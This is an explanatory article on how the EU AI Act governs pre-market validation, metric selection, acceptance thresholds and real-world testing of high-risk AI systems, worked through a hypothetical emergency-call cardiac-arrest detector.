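# Pre-market validation and real-world testing of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

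## Which systems must be tested, by whom and when

Pre-market validation is the testing a company does before it sells an AI system, to show that the system is fit for its intended use. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this testing for "high-risk" AI systems, whose errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system that does well on recorded data can do worse in daily use, so the Act also has rules for trials in real settings before sale and for monitoring afterwards.

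The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording together in its consolidated version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A hypothetical company develops software for emergency dispatch centres. It listens to incoming calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood and every minute of delay lowers the chance of survival. The dispatcher decides what to do. Whether the Act requires the company to test this software depends first on whether the software is high-risk.

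### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 provides two routes to high-risk classification. One is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that covers a bank's system for scoring a person's creditworthiness. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of official examples, includes a system that turns income and payment behaviour into a score to support a mortgage decision.

The other route covers products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. For example, software that looks for tumours in medical scans qualifies when the Medical Devices Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. Since the 2026 amendment, a system that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component,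 unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, fall under the Act's requirements, although the Commission may set aside individual requirements where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The Act applies only in small part to products in Section B, and the sector's own legislation is to include equivalent requirements. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

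The emergency-call system falls under Annex III. Point 5(d) of that annex covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as well as systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them. Software that sorts calls into suspected cardiac arrests and others is classifying them, even though a human decides whether to send an ambulance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes a very similar system, an assistant that monitors the call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, and classes it as high-risk. A tool that only transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords falls outside point 5(d), because it leaves the evaluation to the call-taker.

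Article 6(3) contains an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. It is open to systems that do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment
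- prepare the ground for an assessment.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted. The cardiac-arrest alert would be unlikely to qualify because it is meant to change what the dispatcher does during the call.

The example assumes that the software is not a medical device. A real company would have to settle this early, because recognising a cardiac arrest is close to diagnosis, and several of the European Commission's triage examples under point 5(d) cover only tools that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. If the software were a medical device that needed third-party assessment, the product route would apply, and the company would follow the assessment procedure in medical device law.

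The Act required the Commission to issue classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months late, and still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. However, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports no formal timetable for adoption. It adds that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with binding force. This matters little for the emergency-call system, because the wording of point 5(d) covers it regardless of the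 guidelines. Companies whose systems are nearer the line between transcribing and classifying have more reason to wait for the final text.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The provider has the duty to test. Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. Providers can be based outside the EU, so a company in Canada that sells the cardiac-arrest software to a centre in Portugal is a provider under the Act. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the deployer is the organisation that runs the dispatch centre, not the dispatchers it employs.

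"Placing on the market" means making a system available on the EU market for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. The second term also covers systems that are never sold. If a regional ambulance service built its own cardiac-arrest detector and started using it, the service would be both provider and deployer and would have to test the detector itself.

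What the tests must show depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. Sales claims can therefore widen what must be tested. If a company's instructions limit its software to calls in Danish but it advertises that the software works "in any language", the advertised use is also part of the intended purpose. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a high score on a general speech recognition benchmark would not be enough to demonstrate it.

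The provider's risk analysis must also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. An example would be a dispatcher who starts to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the patient's heart is beating.

### What Articles 8 to 15 require

Eight articles contain the requirements for high-risk systems. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text they come to this:

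- **Article 8, compliance:** The system must meet all the requirements below, in light of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.
- **Article 9, risk management:** The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must test the system before marketing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance.
- **Article 10, data:** The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
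- **Article 11, technical documentation:** Before marketing, the provider must write documentation that demonstrates compliance, and must then keep it current.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** The system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists.
- **Article 13, information for deployers:** The instructions for use must give, among other things, the accuracy that the provider measured and the circumstances that could change it.
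- **Article 14, human oversight:** The design must allow people to supervise the system effectively, which includes disregarding its output and stopping it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** The system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life.

The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, and must be able to defend them as appropriate to the intended purpose. None of these articles sets a numerical level of performance. The Act does not specify, for example, what share of cardiac arrests the software must catch or what rate of false alarms a dispatch centre can tolerate.

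### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" causes trouble because engineers and regulators use it for different things, and the Act contains both uses.

In machine learning, validation is a step in building a model. Article 3(30) follows this usage, defining validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its learning process and its "non-learnable parameters", the settings that the developer chooses because the model does not learn them. The aims include preventing overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones, and underfitting, in which it learns too little from them. The validation set may be part of the training set.

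Pre-market validation is validation in the regulatory sense, which means demonstrating that a system is fit for its purpose. The Act does not define this sense of the word but relies on it in several places. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include "test and validation procedures" carried out before, during and after development, and Article 13 refers to the accuracy level against which the provider has "tested and validated" the system.

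Article 3(32) defines testing data, the third category, as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before marketing. Independence matters because a score used to choose a system is a poor measure of how well it works. Suppose the company tries forty versions of its software on the same validation calls and keeps the version with the best score. Some of that score is luck, since one version was bound to suit those particular calls better than the rest, so reporting it as proof of fitness would probably overstate the system's performance. Only calls that played no part in training or tuning can give a fair estimate of how the chosen version will do on new ones.

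Good testing data are a large part of validation in the regulatory sense, but not all of it. For example, testing software on recorded calls can show whether it recognises a cardiac arrest, but not whether a busy dispatcher notices the alert and acts on it.

### From development to use

The provider's work falls into five stages, of which the second is optional.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Main provisions |
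|---|---|---|
| Development tests | The company trains and tunes the software on recorded calls, then measures it on testing data | Articles 9, 10 and 17 |
| Real-world test (optional) | The company tries the software for a limited time in a working dispatch centre | Articles 57 and 60 |
| Conformity assessment | The company demonstrates that the software meets Articles 8 to 15 | Articles 16 and 43 |
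| Marketing | The company affixes the CE marking and supplies the first dispatch centre | Articles 3(9) to 3(11), 16 and 48 |
| Post-market monitoring | The company collects and reviews experience from the centres that use the software | Article 72 |

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before marketing from the Act's scope, which seems to conflict with the requirement in Article 9(8) to test systems before marketing. The most likely reading is that the Act does not regulate a company's laboratory work while it is under way, but that the company cannot lawfully market the system without evidence from tests that meet Article 9. The exclusion does not cover real-world tests, which the Act regulates directly.

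Article 3(57) defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. A real-world test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the company meets the Act's conditions, which include a written plan. Article 60 allows such testing at any time before the system goes on the market.

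The Act therefore has no category called "post-market real-world testing", although the phrase is in common use. Once the company has supplied the software to a dispatch centre for ordinary use, it can no longer run a real-world test of that system, so it could not sell an untested product and treat its customers' first year of use as the test.

People who use the phrase usually mean one of several activities covered by other rules. A provider that tracks how many cardiac arrests its software misses across its customers is doing post-market monitoring under Article 72, and Article 9 requires it to use the results in its risk management. A dispatch centre that checks the software's alerts against its own ambulance records is monitoring the system's operation as a deployer under Article 26(5). A death to which a missed alert contributed may be a "serious incident", which is reported under Article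 73. If the provider has reason to think that the software no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. An unplanned change that affects compliance, or any change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed, is a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment.

### When the rules apply

The amended Article 113 postpones the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the duties of providers and deployers. These now apply from **2 December 2027** to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including the emergency-call software, and from **2 August 2028** to systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product. Under the original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied by 2 August 2026 and all of the Act's rules by 2 August 2027.

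The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others were still in preparation, so companies designing their tests then had to work without the detailed technical rules that the Act presupposes.

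Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the recitals to the amendment, this depends on when the first unit of a given type and model was lawfully sold or used. If that was before the relevant date, the provider may keep supplying units of the same design without new certification. After a significant design change, the provider must comply in full, including with conformity assessment.

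As an exception, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by **2 August 2030**, whether or not the systems have changed.

The emergency-call company's obligations depend on when it launches the software and who its customers are. If it first sells the software in January 2028, all the requirements apply from the start. If it first sells it in mid-2027 to a private ambulance operator and doesn't change the design, it may never have to run the tests that Article 9 prescribes. However, public authorities run many dispatch centres, and a version intended for them would have to comply by August 2030. The rule gives providers a reason to launch early and then not improve their product, even though newer data might make this software better.

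## Choosing metrics before the test

A metric is a quantity that a provider calculates from test results, such as the share of cardiac arrests that its software detects. Article 9(8), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The most natural reading of a probabilistic threshold is an acceptance threshold, the value a metric must reach, with a stated confidence, for the system to pass. The provider has to choose the metric before it can set the threshold.

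### What fixing a metric in advance prevents

Suppose the emergency-call company tests its software on 10,000 recorded calls, 100 of them cardiac arrests, without first choosing a metric. The software raises an alert on 70 of the arrests and 50 of the other calls. The company calculates several metrics and reports that the software classified 99.2% of all calls correctly, leaving out that it caught only 70% of the arrests. The reported figure is true, but the company would have picked whichever metric looked best, so the test was very unlikely to produce a bad result.

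Luck makes this worse, as it does when a company picks the best of forty versions on the same calls. Suppose a system that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing on any single metric. If the company tries ten independent metrics, the system has a 40% chance of passing on at least one. Metrics calculated from the same calls overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

After naming the metric, the company can still change the result by changing which calls it counts. Suppose 20 of the 100 arrest calls ended within thirty seconds and the software missed all of them. If the company leaves those calls out, the share caught rises from 70% (70 of 100) to 87.5% (70 of 80). The company may have a good reason to exclude very short calls, but it should give that reason before it knows how the exclusion affects the result. A complete definition therefore includes which calls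 count, how the company confirms that a call was a cardiac arrest, and how soon an alert must come.

Article 9(8) does not stop a provider from calculating more metrics after the test. This is often useful, since testing under Article 9(6) is also meant to identify the right measures against risk. But the extra metrics cannot replace the ones fixed in advance. A provider that later thinks it chose badly should define a better metric and test on new calls. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires dated and signed test reports but does not mention a dated test plan. A company should still keep one if it wants to prove that it chose its metrics first.

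### Five metrics on one system

The emergency-call software gives each call a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score passes the operating threshold. The five metrics below measure different aspects of its performance, using figures from the test just described.

- Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall, is the share of actual cardiac arrests on which the software raises an alert. Here it is 70 of 100, or 70%.
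- Specificity is the share of other calls on which the software raises no alert. Here it is 9,850 of 9,900, or 99.5%.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 70 of 120, or 58%, and it would be lower if arrests were rarer among the calls.
- Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. If the software presents its scores as probabilities, about 30 of every 50 calls with a score of 0.6 should be arrests.
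- The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen cardiac arrest gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other call. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The curve in question plots sensitivity against the rate of false alerts at every possible operating threshold.

If the company halved every score, calibration would be ruined, but the area under the curve would stay the same because the order of the calls would not change. Poor calibration matters if the dispatcher sees the score, and much less if the dispatcher sees only an alert. The area under the curve also covers all thresholds, while a dispatch centre uses only one. A developer can raise the area by ranking missed arrests above more of the harmless calls, but if all of these calls stay below the threshold, dispatchers will see no more alerts than before.

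The choice among these metrics can affect which of two products looks better. In the table, System B is the software from the example, and System A is a rival that raises alerts more readily. The last column shows a program that never raises an alert.

| Result on 10,000 calls | System A | System B | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests flagged, of 100 | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| False alerts, of 9,900 other calls | 198 | 50 | 0 |
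| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 58% | undefined |
| All calls classified correctly | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

System A is better on sensitivity, and System B is better on the three rows below it. The bottom row, which statisticians call accuracy, also ranks a program that never reports an arrest above System A, because 99% of the calls are not arrests and the program is right about all of those. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by always reporting no melanoma.

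Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the Commission, in its request for technical standards, describes accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which its developer designed it, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A provider can therefore meet the Act's accuracy requirement without using the share of correct answers, and for rare events it is usually better off avoiding that measure.

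### From intended purpose to metric

Neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a particular use. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further compliance guidelines. Until then, providers have to work out suitable metrics themselves.

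Article 3 suggests how, by defining risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A provider can begin with what the system is for, ask how somebody could come to harm, work out which error would cause that harm, and then choose a metric that counts the error. The purpose of the emergency-call software is to help a dispatcher recognise a cardiac arrest sooner, which leads to metrics like these:

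| Harm | Error behind it | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A patient gets help too late | The alert is missing or late | Share of arrests flagged within the first minute |
| Another caller waits | The software raises a false alert | False alerts per 1,000 calls |
| One group of patients gets worse help | Missed arrests are concentrated in that group | Sensitivity for each group |
| The dispatcher drops a correct suspicion | The dispatcher treats silence as reassurance | Share of arrests that dispatchers recognise with and without the software |

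The metric in the first row differs from ordinary sensitivity, which would count an alert as a success even if it arrived after the dispatcher had started giving instructions for chest compressions, when it is of no use to the patient.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, along with the metrics for possible discriminatory effects. Article 9(9) also requires providers to consider the effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 cardiac arrests the caller was not a native speaker of the local language. System A might catch 73 of the 80 arrests reported by native speakers and 12 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity would still be 85%, but it would be 91% for native speakers and 60% for the others. The provider also has to choose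 which metric to compare across groups. Equal sensitivity is a sensible goal here because the harm is a missed arrest. An equal rate of alerts would be a poor goal because cardiac arrests may be more common in some groups, and equalising the alerts would then mean missing arrests or adding false alerts.

The final row concerns the dispatcher and the software together. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output. Testing the software alone cannot detect this bias or show how much the software helps dispatchers. Suppose dispatchers working unaided recognise 75 of the 100 arrests. System A flags 72 of those 75 and 13 of the 25 that the dispatchers miss. System B flags only 50 of the 75, but 20 of the 25. If dispatchers act on every alert and otherwise work as before, they will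 recognise 88 arrests with System A and 95 with System B. System B helps more, even though it flags fewer arrests overall, because it flags more of the ones that dispatchers miss.

The level of performance a system needs depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two melanoma detectors, one that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up and one that supplements visits to a general practitioner. The first has to outperform dermatologists at the same task, while a lower level may be enough for the second. The researchers argue that machine learning research mostly compares models with one another, whereas the Act calls for evaluating the system in its application.

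### When a metric measures the wrong thing

Every metric in the table above depends on labels, the answers the provider checks the system's output against. If the labels are wrong, a high score can mean very little. Suppose the company labels a call as a cardiac arrest only when the dispatcher recorded one at the time. Software that copied the dispatchers exactly would then have a sensitivity of 100%, even though it missed the same 25 arrests they did and added nothing to their work. The company would do better to take its labels from ambulance and hospital records, which show what was wrong with the patient.

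In recruitment, a better label is harder to find. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Such a system should predict how well an applicant would do the job, but employers rarely have a record of this for everyone who applied. They do have records of whom they shortlisted or hired, so providers use these past decisions as a proxy for merit, which they cannot measure directly.

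Suppose 50 men and 50 women once applied for jobs at a company, and 20 in each group would have done the job well. Recruiters shortlisted 16 of the suitable men, 8 of the suitable women and nobody else. A system that reproduces this shortlist matches the record in every case, so its sensitivity against the record is 100% for both men and women. Measured against actual suitability, its sensitivity is 80% for men and 40% for women. Calculating more metrics from the same labels would not reveal this gap. The difference in how many men and women the system selects would be a reason to investigate, but only better evidence of suitability can show whether the system misses more of the suitable women.

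Later job performance is a closer measure of merit, but it is available only for the people the company hired, and the ratings often come from managers who may share the recruiters' preferences. The provider could instead ask several experts to rate old applications with the names removed, or use tests of skills that the job requires. Both cost money and still involve judgement.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn the Act's requirements into a list of questions for providers. The group, which includes staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, considered a recruitment system that uses another company's large language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Their toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions. On metrics, they ask the provider to document:

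- which metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined, why these suit the intended purpose, and which alternatives it considered
- how each metric relates to the risks the provider identified under Article 9, and whether it captures performance for different groups
- whether the data measure skills that the job needs or only proxies for them
- how the provider made sure that the label represents the intended purpose at every step, including the scoring of candidates
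- what instructions the people who labelled the data received about who counts as the "best" candidate, and whether that judgement is subjective
- how it dealt with errors and subjectivity in past hiring decisions.

These questions make Article 10(2)(d) concrete, which requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. They matter even though the system in the paper is not trained on the employer's own records. If the provider tests the system against past shortlists, the provider will choose the language model and settings that agree most closely with past recruiters, and the system will then reflect those recruiters' preferences. Article 10(6) covers this situation by applying the rules on data quality to the testing data alone when a provider develops a system without training a model.

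Punzi and colleagues suggest ablation tests as one form of evidence that does not depend on a label. The provider removes an item from a CV, such as the name of a university, and measures how much the score changes. A large change would suggest that the score rests partly on the university's prestige, which they treat as a typical proxy for economic background. The toolkit is untried, since they leave studies with users to later work. Providers also have to give reasons, but the toolkit does not define which reasons are good enough, so a provider could answer all 488 questions and still have chosen a poor metric.

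### How far these choices are value judgements

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in any evaluation of performance: which metrics to select, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the acceptance thresholds. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each one looks technical but also determines which errors, risks and harms are acceptable.

The choice between the two emergency-call systems depends on how the company balances missed arrests against false alerts. System A misses 15 arrests and raises 198 false alerts, while System B misses 30 and raises 50. If the company counts one missed arrest as equal to *U* false alerts, the weighted total of errors is 15*U* + 198 for System A and 30*U* + 50 for System B. The totals are equal when *U* is just under 10. The company should therefore choose System A if it thinks a missed arrest is worse than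 ten false alerts, and System B if it thinks a missed arrest is only as bad as five. Running both systems on another million calls would make the error rates more certain but would not determine what *U* should be.

Standard combined scores do not avoid the problem, because each has a weighting built in. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, is 0.44 for System A and 0.64 for System B. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 91.5% for System A and 84.7% for System B. A developer who adopts either score out of habit has therefore chosen which system ranks higher, perhaps without realising it. The paper leans towards reporting metrics separately for this reason, and notes that the Act explicitly calls for separate figures by group but not by metric.

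The paper also questions whether *U* makes sense at all, since it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. A company that rejects this trade-off can set separate thresholds instead, for example a sensitivity of at least 80% and no more than 25 false alerts per 1,000 calls. System A would pass and System B would fail. But the company still makes a value judgement when it chooses the thresholds, as the paper says it will.

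The argument is weaker where one option is plainly better. Nobody would prefer the program that never raises an alert, whatever their values, so a metric that ranks it above System A is mistaken. If one system caught more cardiac arrests and raised fewer false alerts, the company could choose it without settling *U*. Some apparent disagreements about values are also disagreements about facts. A false alert might take up ten seconds of a dispatcher's time, or it might send the only nearby ambulance to somebody who has fainted, and the company can find out how often each happens.

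The paper's case seems weakest for measurement choices. It argues that developers decide which characteristics to balance when dividing their data, and that a sample balanced separately for sex and for ethnicity can still produce inaccurate estimates of performance for Black women. Deciding which groups to check separately is a value judgement, but whether the sample includes enough people from a group to support a conclusion is a statistical question.

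The Act leaves the value judgements to the provider, which must explain in its technical documentation why its metrics are appropriate and what trade-offs it made. The provider has a commercial incentive to put avoiding false alerts ahead of catching arrests, because the dispatch centres that buy the software notice every false alert, while a missed arrest looks to them like any other call without an alert. Patients whose arrests are missed have no part in the purchase. This is another reason to fix the metrics before the test, when the provider is less able to choose whatever weighting lets its product pass. The protection is only partial, because a provider that has spent two years developing its software will have a fair idea of where it is weak.

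### What the provider must tell deployers

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(b) goes into more detail. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the instructions must include:

- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and "which can be expected", with the metrics for accuracy
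- any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level
- any known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- when appropriate, the system's performance for specific persons or groups
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and other relevant information about the data sets
- where applicable, the information that deployers need to interpret the output and use it properly.

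The words "which can be expected" mean that the company should report more than a test result. If it knows that its recordings were clearer than the calls a dispatch centre receives, it should state the level the centre can expect on its own calls, or at least say that the level will probably be lower.

Article 13(2) also requires the instructions to be complete, correct and clear, and Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements. Claiming only that System B is "99.2% accurate" would be hard to reconcile with either. The company could instead say that the software flagged 70 of 100 confirmed cardiac arrests in a test on 10,000 recorded calls, that 50 of its 120 alerts were false, and how the results differed between groups of callers. A dispatcher can understand these figures without training in statistics. Punzi and colleagues would have providers check whether the person who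 oversees the system understands the declared accuracy, whether the instructions explain what to do if accuracy drops, and whether a provider that gives no figures for groups states that it considers them inappropriate.

Deployers are entitled to less information than the authorities. The provider's reasons for choosing its metrics belong in the technical documentation, which is for authorities and notified bodies, and Article 13 does not require it to share them with customers. A dispatch centre will learn from the instructions that System B has a sensitivity of 70%, but unless it asks before signing the contract, it may not learn that the provider chose not to lower the operating threshold, which would have detected more arrests, because of the false alerts.

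## Setting a threshold and showing that it is met

The acceptance threshold is the pass mark for the test, such as a sensitivity above 85%. The operating threshold is a product setting, the score above which the software raises an alert, but it affects whether the software passes the test.

Suppose the emergency-call software alerts at scores above 0.7, catches 70 of 100 cardiac arrests and raises 50 false alerts. With the operating threshold lowered to 0.5, it might catch 86 arrests and raise 300 false alerts. It would then meet a minimum sensitivity of 80%, although the scores are the same and the software is no better at distinguishing arrests from other calls.

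The company should therefore fix both numbers before the test. It should choose the operating threshold on validation data, because choosing it on the testing data would probably inflate the result, as picking the best of forty versions does. The result holds only for the threshold the company tested, which matters if a dispatch centre can adjust it.

### What "probabilistic threshold" can mean

The Act does not define the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8), which could mean any of these:

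- **A rate in the test:** the software must catch at least 85% of the arrests in the test.
- **A rate with a stated confidence:** the test must give 95% confidence that the software catches more than 85% of arrests in general, including those outside the test.
- **A probability of harm:** the chance that a missed alert delays help must stay below, say, 1 in 10,000 calls.
- **The operating threshold:** the software must alert when it puts the probability of an arrest above a given score.

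The operating threshold fits the text worst. Article 9(8) requires testing against the thresholds, so it must be possible for a system to fail them, and a system can't fail a threshold that is just one of its settings. A probability of harm fits the Act's definition of risk, but a test on recorded calls can only count errors, and the company would need further assumptions to estimate the probability of harm from those errors.

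The wording permits a simple rate in the test. A provider could then test its software on ten arrests, catch nine and declare success, although software with a true sensitivity of 70% would catch at least nine about 15% of the time. Such a test is hard to reconcile with Article 9(6), which requires testing to "ensure" that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A rate with a stated confidence level is the safest choice for a provider, since a system that meets it also meets the simple rate.

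### Justifying the acceptance threshold

Article 9(5), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires measures that leave a residual risk which "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. It does not specify who decides this or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, and it uses the acceptance threshold to express its judgement as a number that others can challenge.

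A provider could justify a pass mark by comparing it with current human performance. In the earlier example, dispatchers working unaided recognised 75 of 100 arrests. With so few cases, their true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 65% to 83%, so software that met a pass mark of 85% would outperform them. The comparison is fair only if the dispatchers and the software are tested on the same calls and have the same time to decide. It can also set a low standard, because mediocre software would look acceptable next to an understaffed centre that misses many arrests.

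The company could instead compare its product with a system that dispatch centres already use. It might accept slightly lower sensitivity in return for fewer false alerts, but if five successive products were each two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity would fall from 85% to 75%. Since Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, the company should compare its software with a good current system, even if its customers own an older one.

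The approach closest to Article 9(5) starts from how much harm is tolerable. If a centre takes 100,000 calls a year, about 1,000 of them (1%) will be cardiac arrests, and its dispatchers will miss 250 of those. If the health service will tolerate no more than 100 unrecognised arrests, the software has to catch 150 of the 250, or 60%, assuming that dispatchers act on every alert. Someone has to choose the limit of 100, and the company's choice would be easier to defend if it had consulted dispatch centres and patients.

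Even if a system reaches the acceptance threshold, Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If a simple change would raise sensitivity from 86% to 92%, the company could hardly refuse to make it on the grounds that 86% already passes.

### How many cardiac arrests a test needs

Suppose the company sets out to show a sensitivity above 85% and believes that its software achieves 90%. It accepts at most a 5% risk that software with a sensitivity of only 85% passes by chance, and a 20% risk that software with a sensitivity of 90% fails by chance. Software that achieves 90% then has an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power.

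The number of arrests, *n*, follows from these choices. In repeated tests, the share of arrests that the software catches varies around its true sensitivity *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true sensitivity of 85% this is 0.357/√*n*, and for 90% it is 0.300/√*n*. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard errors below it. The lowest passing result must therefore satisfy two conditions:

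- To stop 95% of tests of 85% software, it must be 0.85 + 1.645 × 0.357/√*n*.
- To let through 80% of tests of 90% software, it must be 0.90 − 0.842 × 0.300/√*n*.

Setting the two equal gives 0.840/√*n* = 0.05, so √*n* is about 16.8 and *n* is about 282. The lowest passing result is then 88.5%, so the software has to catch at least 250 of the 282 arrests to show that it catches more than 85% in general.

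If 1% of calls are cardiac arrests, 282 arrests correspond to about 28,000 unselected calls. That is only an average, and a company that wanted to be 95% sure of getting enough arrests would need about 31,000. The requirement also depends heavily on how good the software really is:

| True sensitivity | Arrests needed to show more than 85% | Unselected calls |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 823 | 82,300 |
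| 90% | 282 | 28,200 |
| 92% | 136 | 13,600 |

The company can report the result as a lower confidence bound, the lowest true sensitivity reasonably compatible with the test result. System A from the previous section caught 85 of 100 arrests, which appeared to clear a threshold of 80%. Its one-sided 95% lower bound is about 78%, so it would miss the threshold if the company required 95% confidence.

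Collecting known arrests from hospital records would be cheaper than waiting for them among ordinary calls. The company could use these cases to estimate sensitivity, but they would distort the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, about 98% of alerts would be correct in a test with equal numbers of arrests and other calls, but only 30% would be correct in a dispatch centre where 1% of calls are arrests. The company would still need a sample of ordinary calls to estimate how many false alerts dispatchers will see.

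### Tests that allow no failures

Some functions should almost never fail. For example, when the emergency-call software raises an alert, the alert should appear on the dispatcher's screen. Suppose the company wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of alerts fail to appear.

If the true failure rate were 1%, each alert would have a 99% chance of appearing, and *n* alerts in a row would all appear with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company needs that probability to be no more than 5%, so that a run with no failures would be unlikely unless the failure rate were below 1%. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.07. The company must therefore test 299 alerts and see every one appear.

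Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, propose the same calculation for AI systems that inspect medical devices in the factory. They consider products such as pacemakers and heart valves, and software that does not keep learning once it is in use. Human inspectors do most of this work today. The authors assume that the Act would treat the inspection software as high-risk, and they observe that it sets no numerical threshold for validation. Manufacturers already use a formula called the success-run theorem:

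*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Reliability here is the probability that the inspection gives the correct result. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which again require 299 cases.

The method requires the system to catch every defect in the study, unless the manufacturer planned to allow one miss and tested 473 cases instead. The formula also assumes that cases are independent and have the same chance of failure, which is doubtful if many test images show the same defect on the same production line. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite industry practice under which 25% to 50% of test items are defective, with artificial defects used where real ones are scarce. The 99% would then apply to that mixture, which may be easier or harder than what the factory produces.

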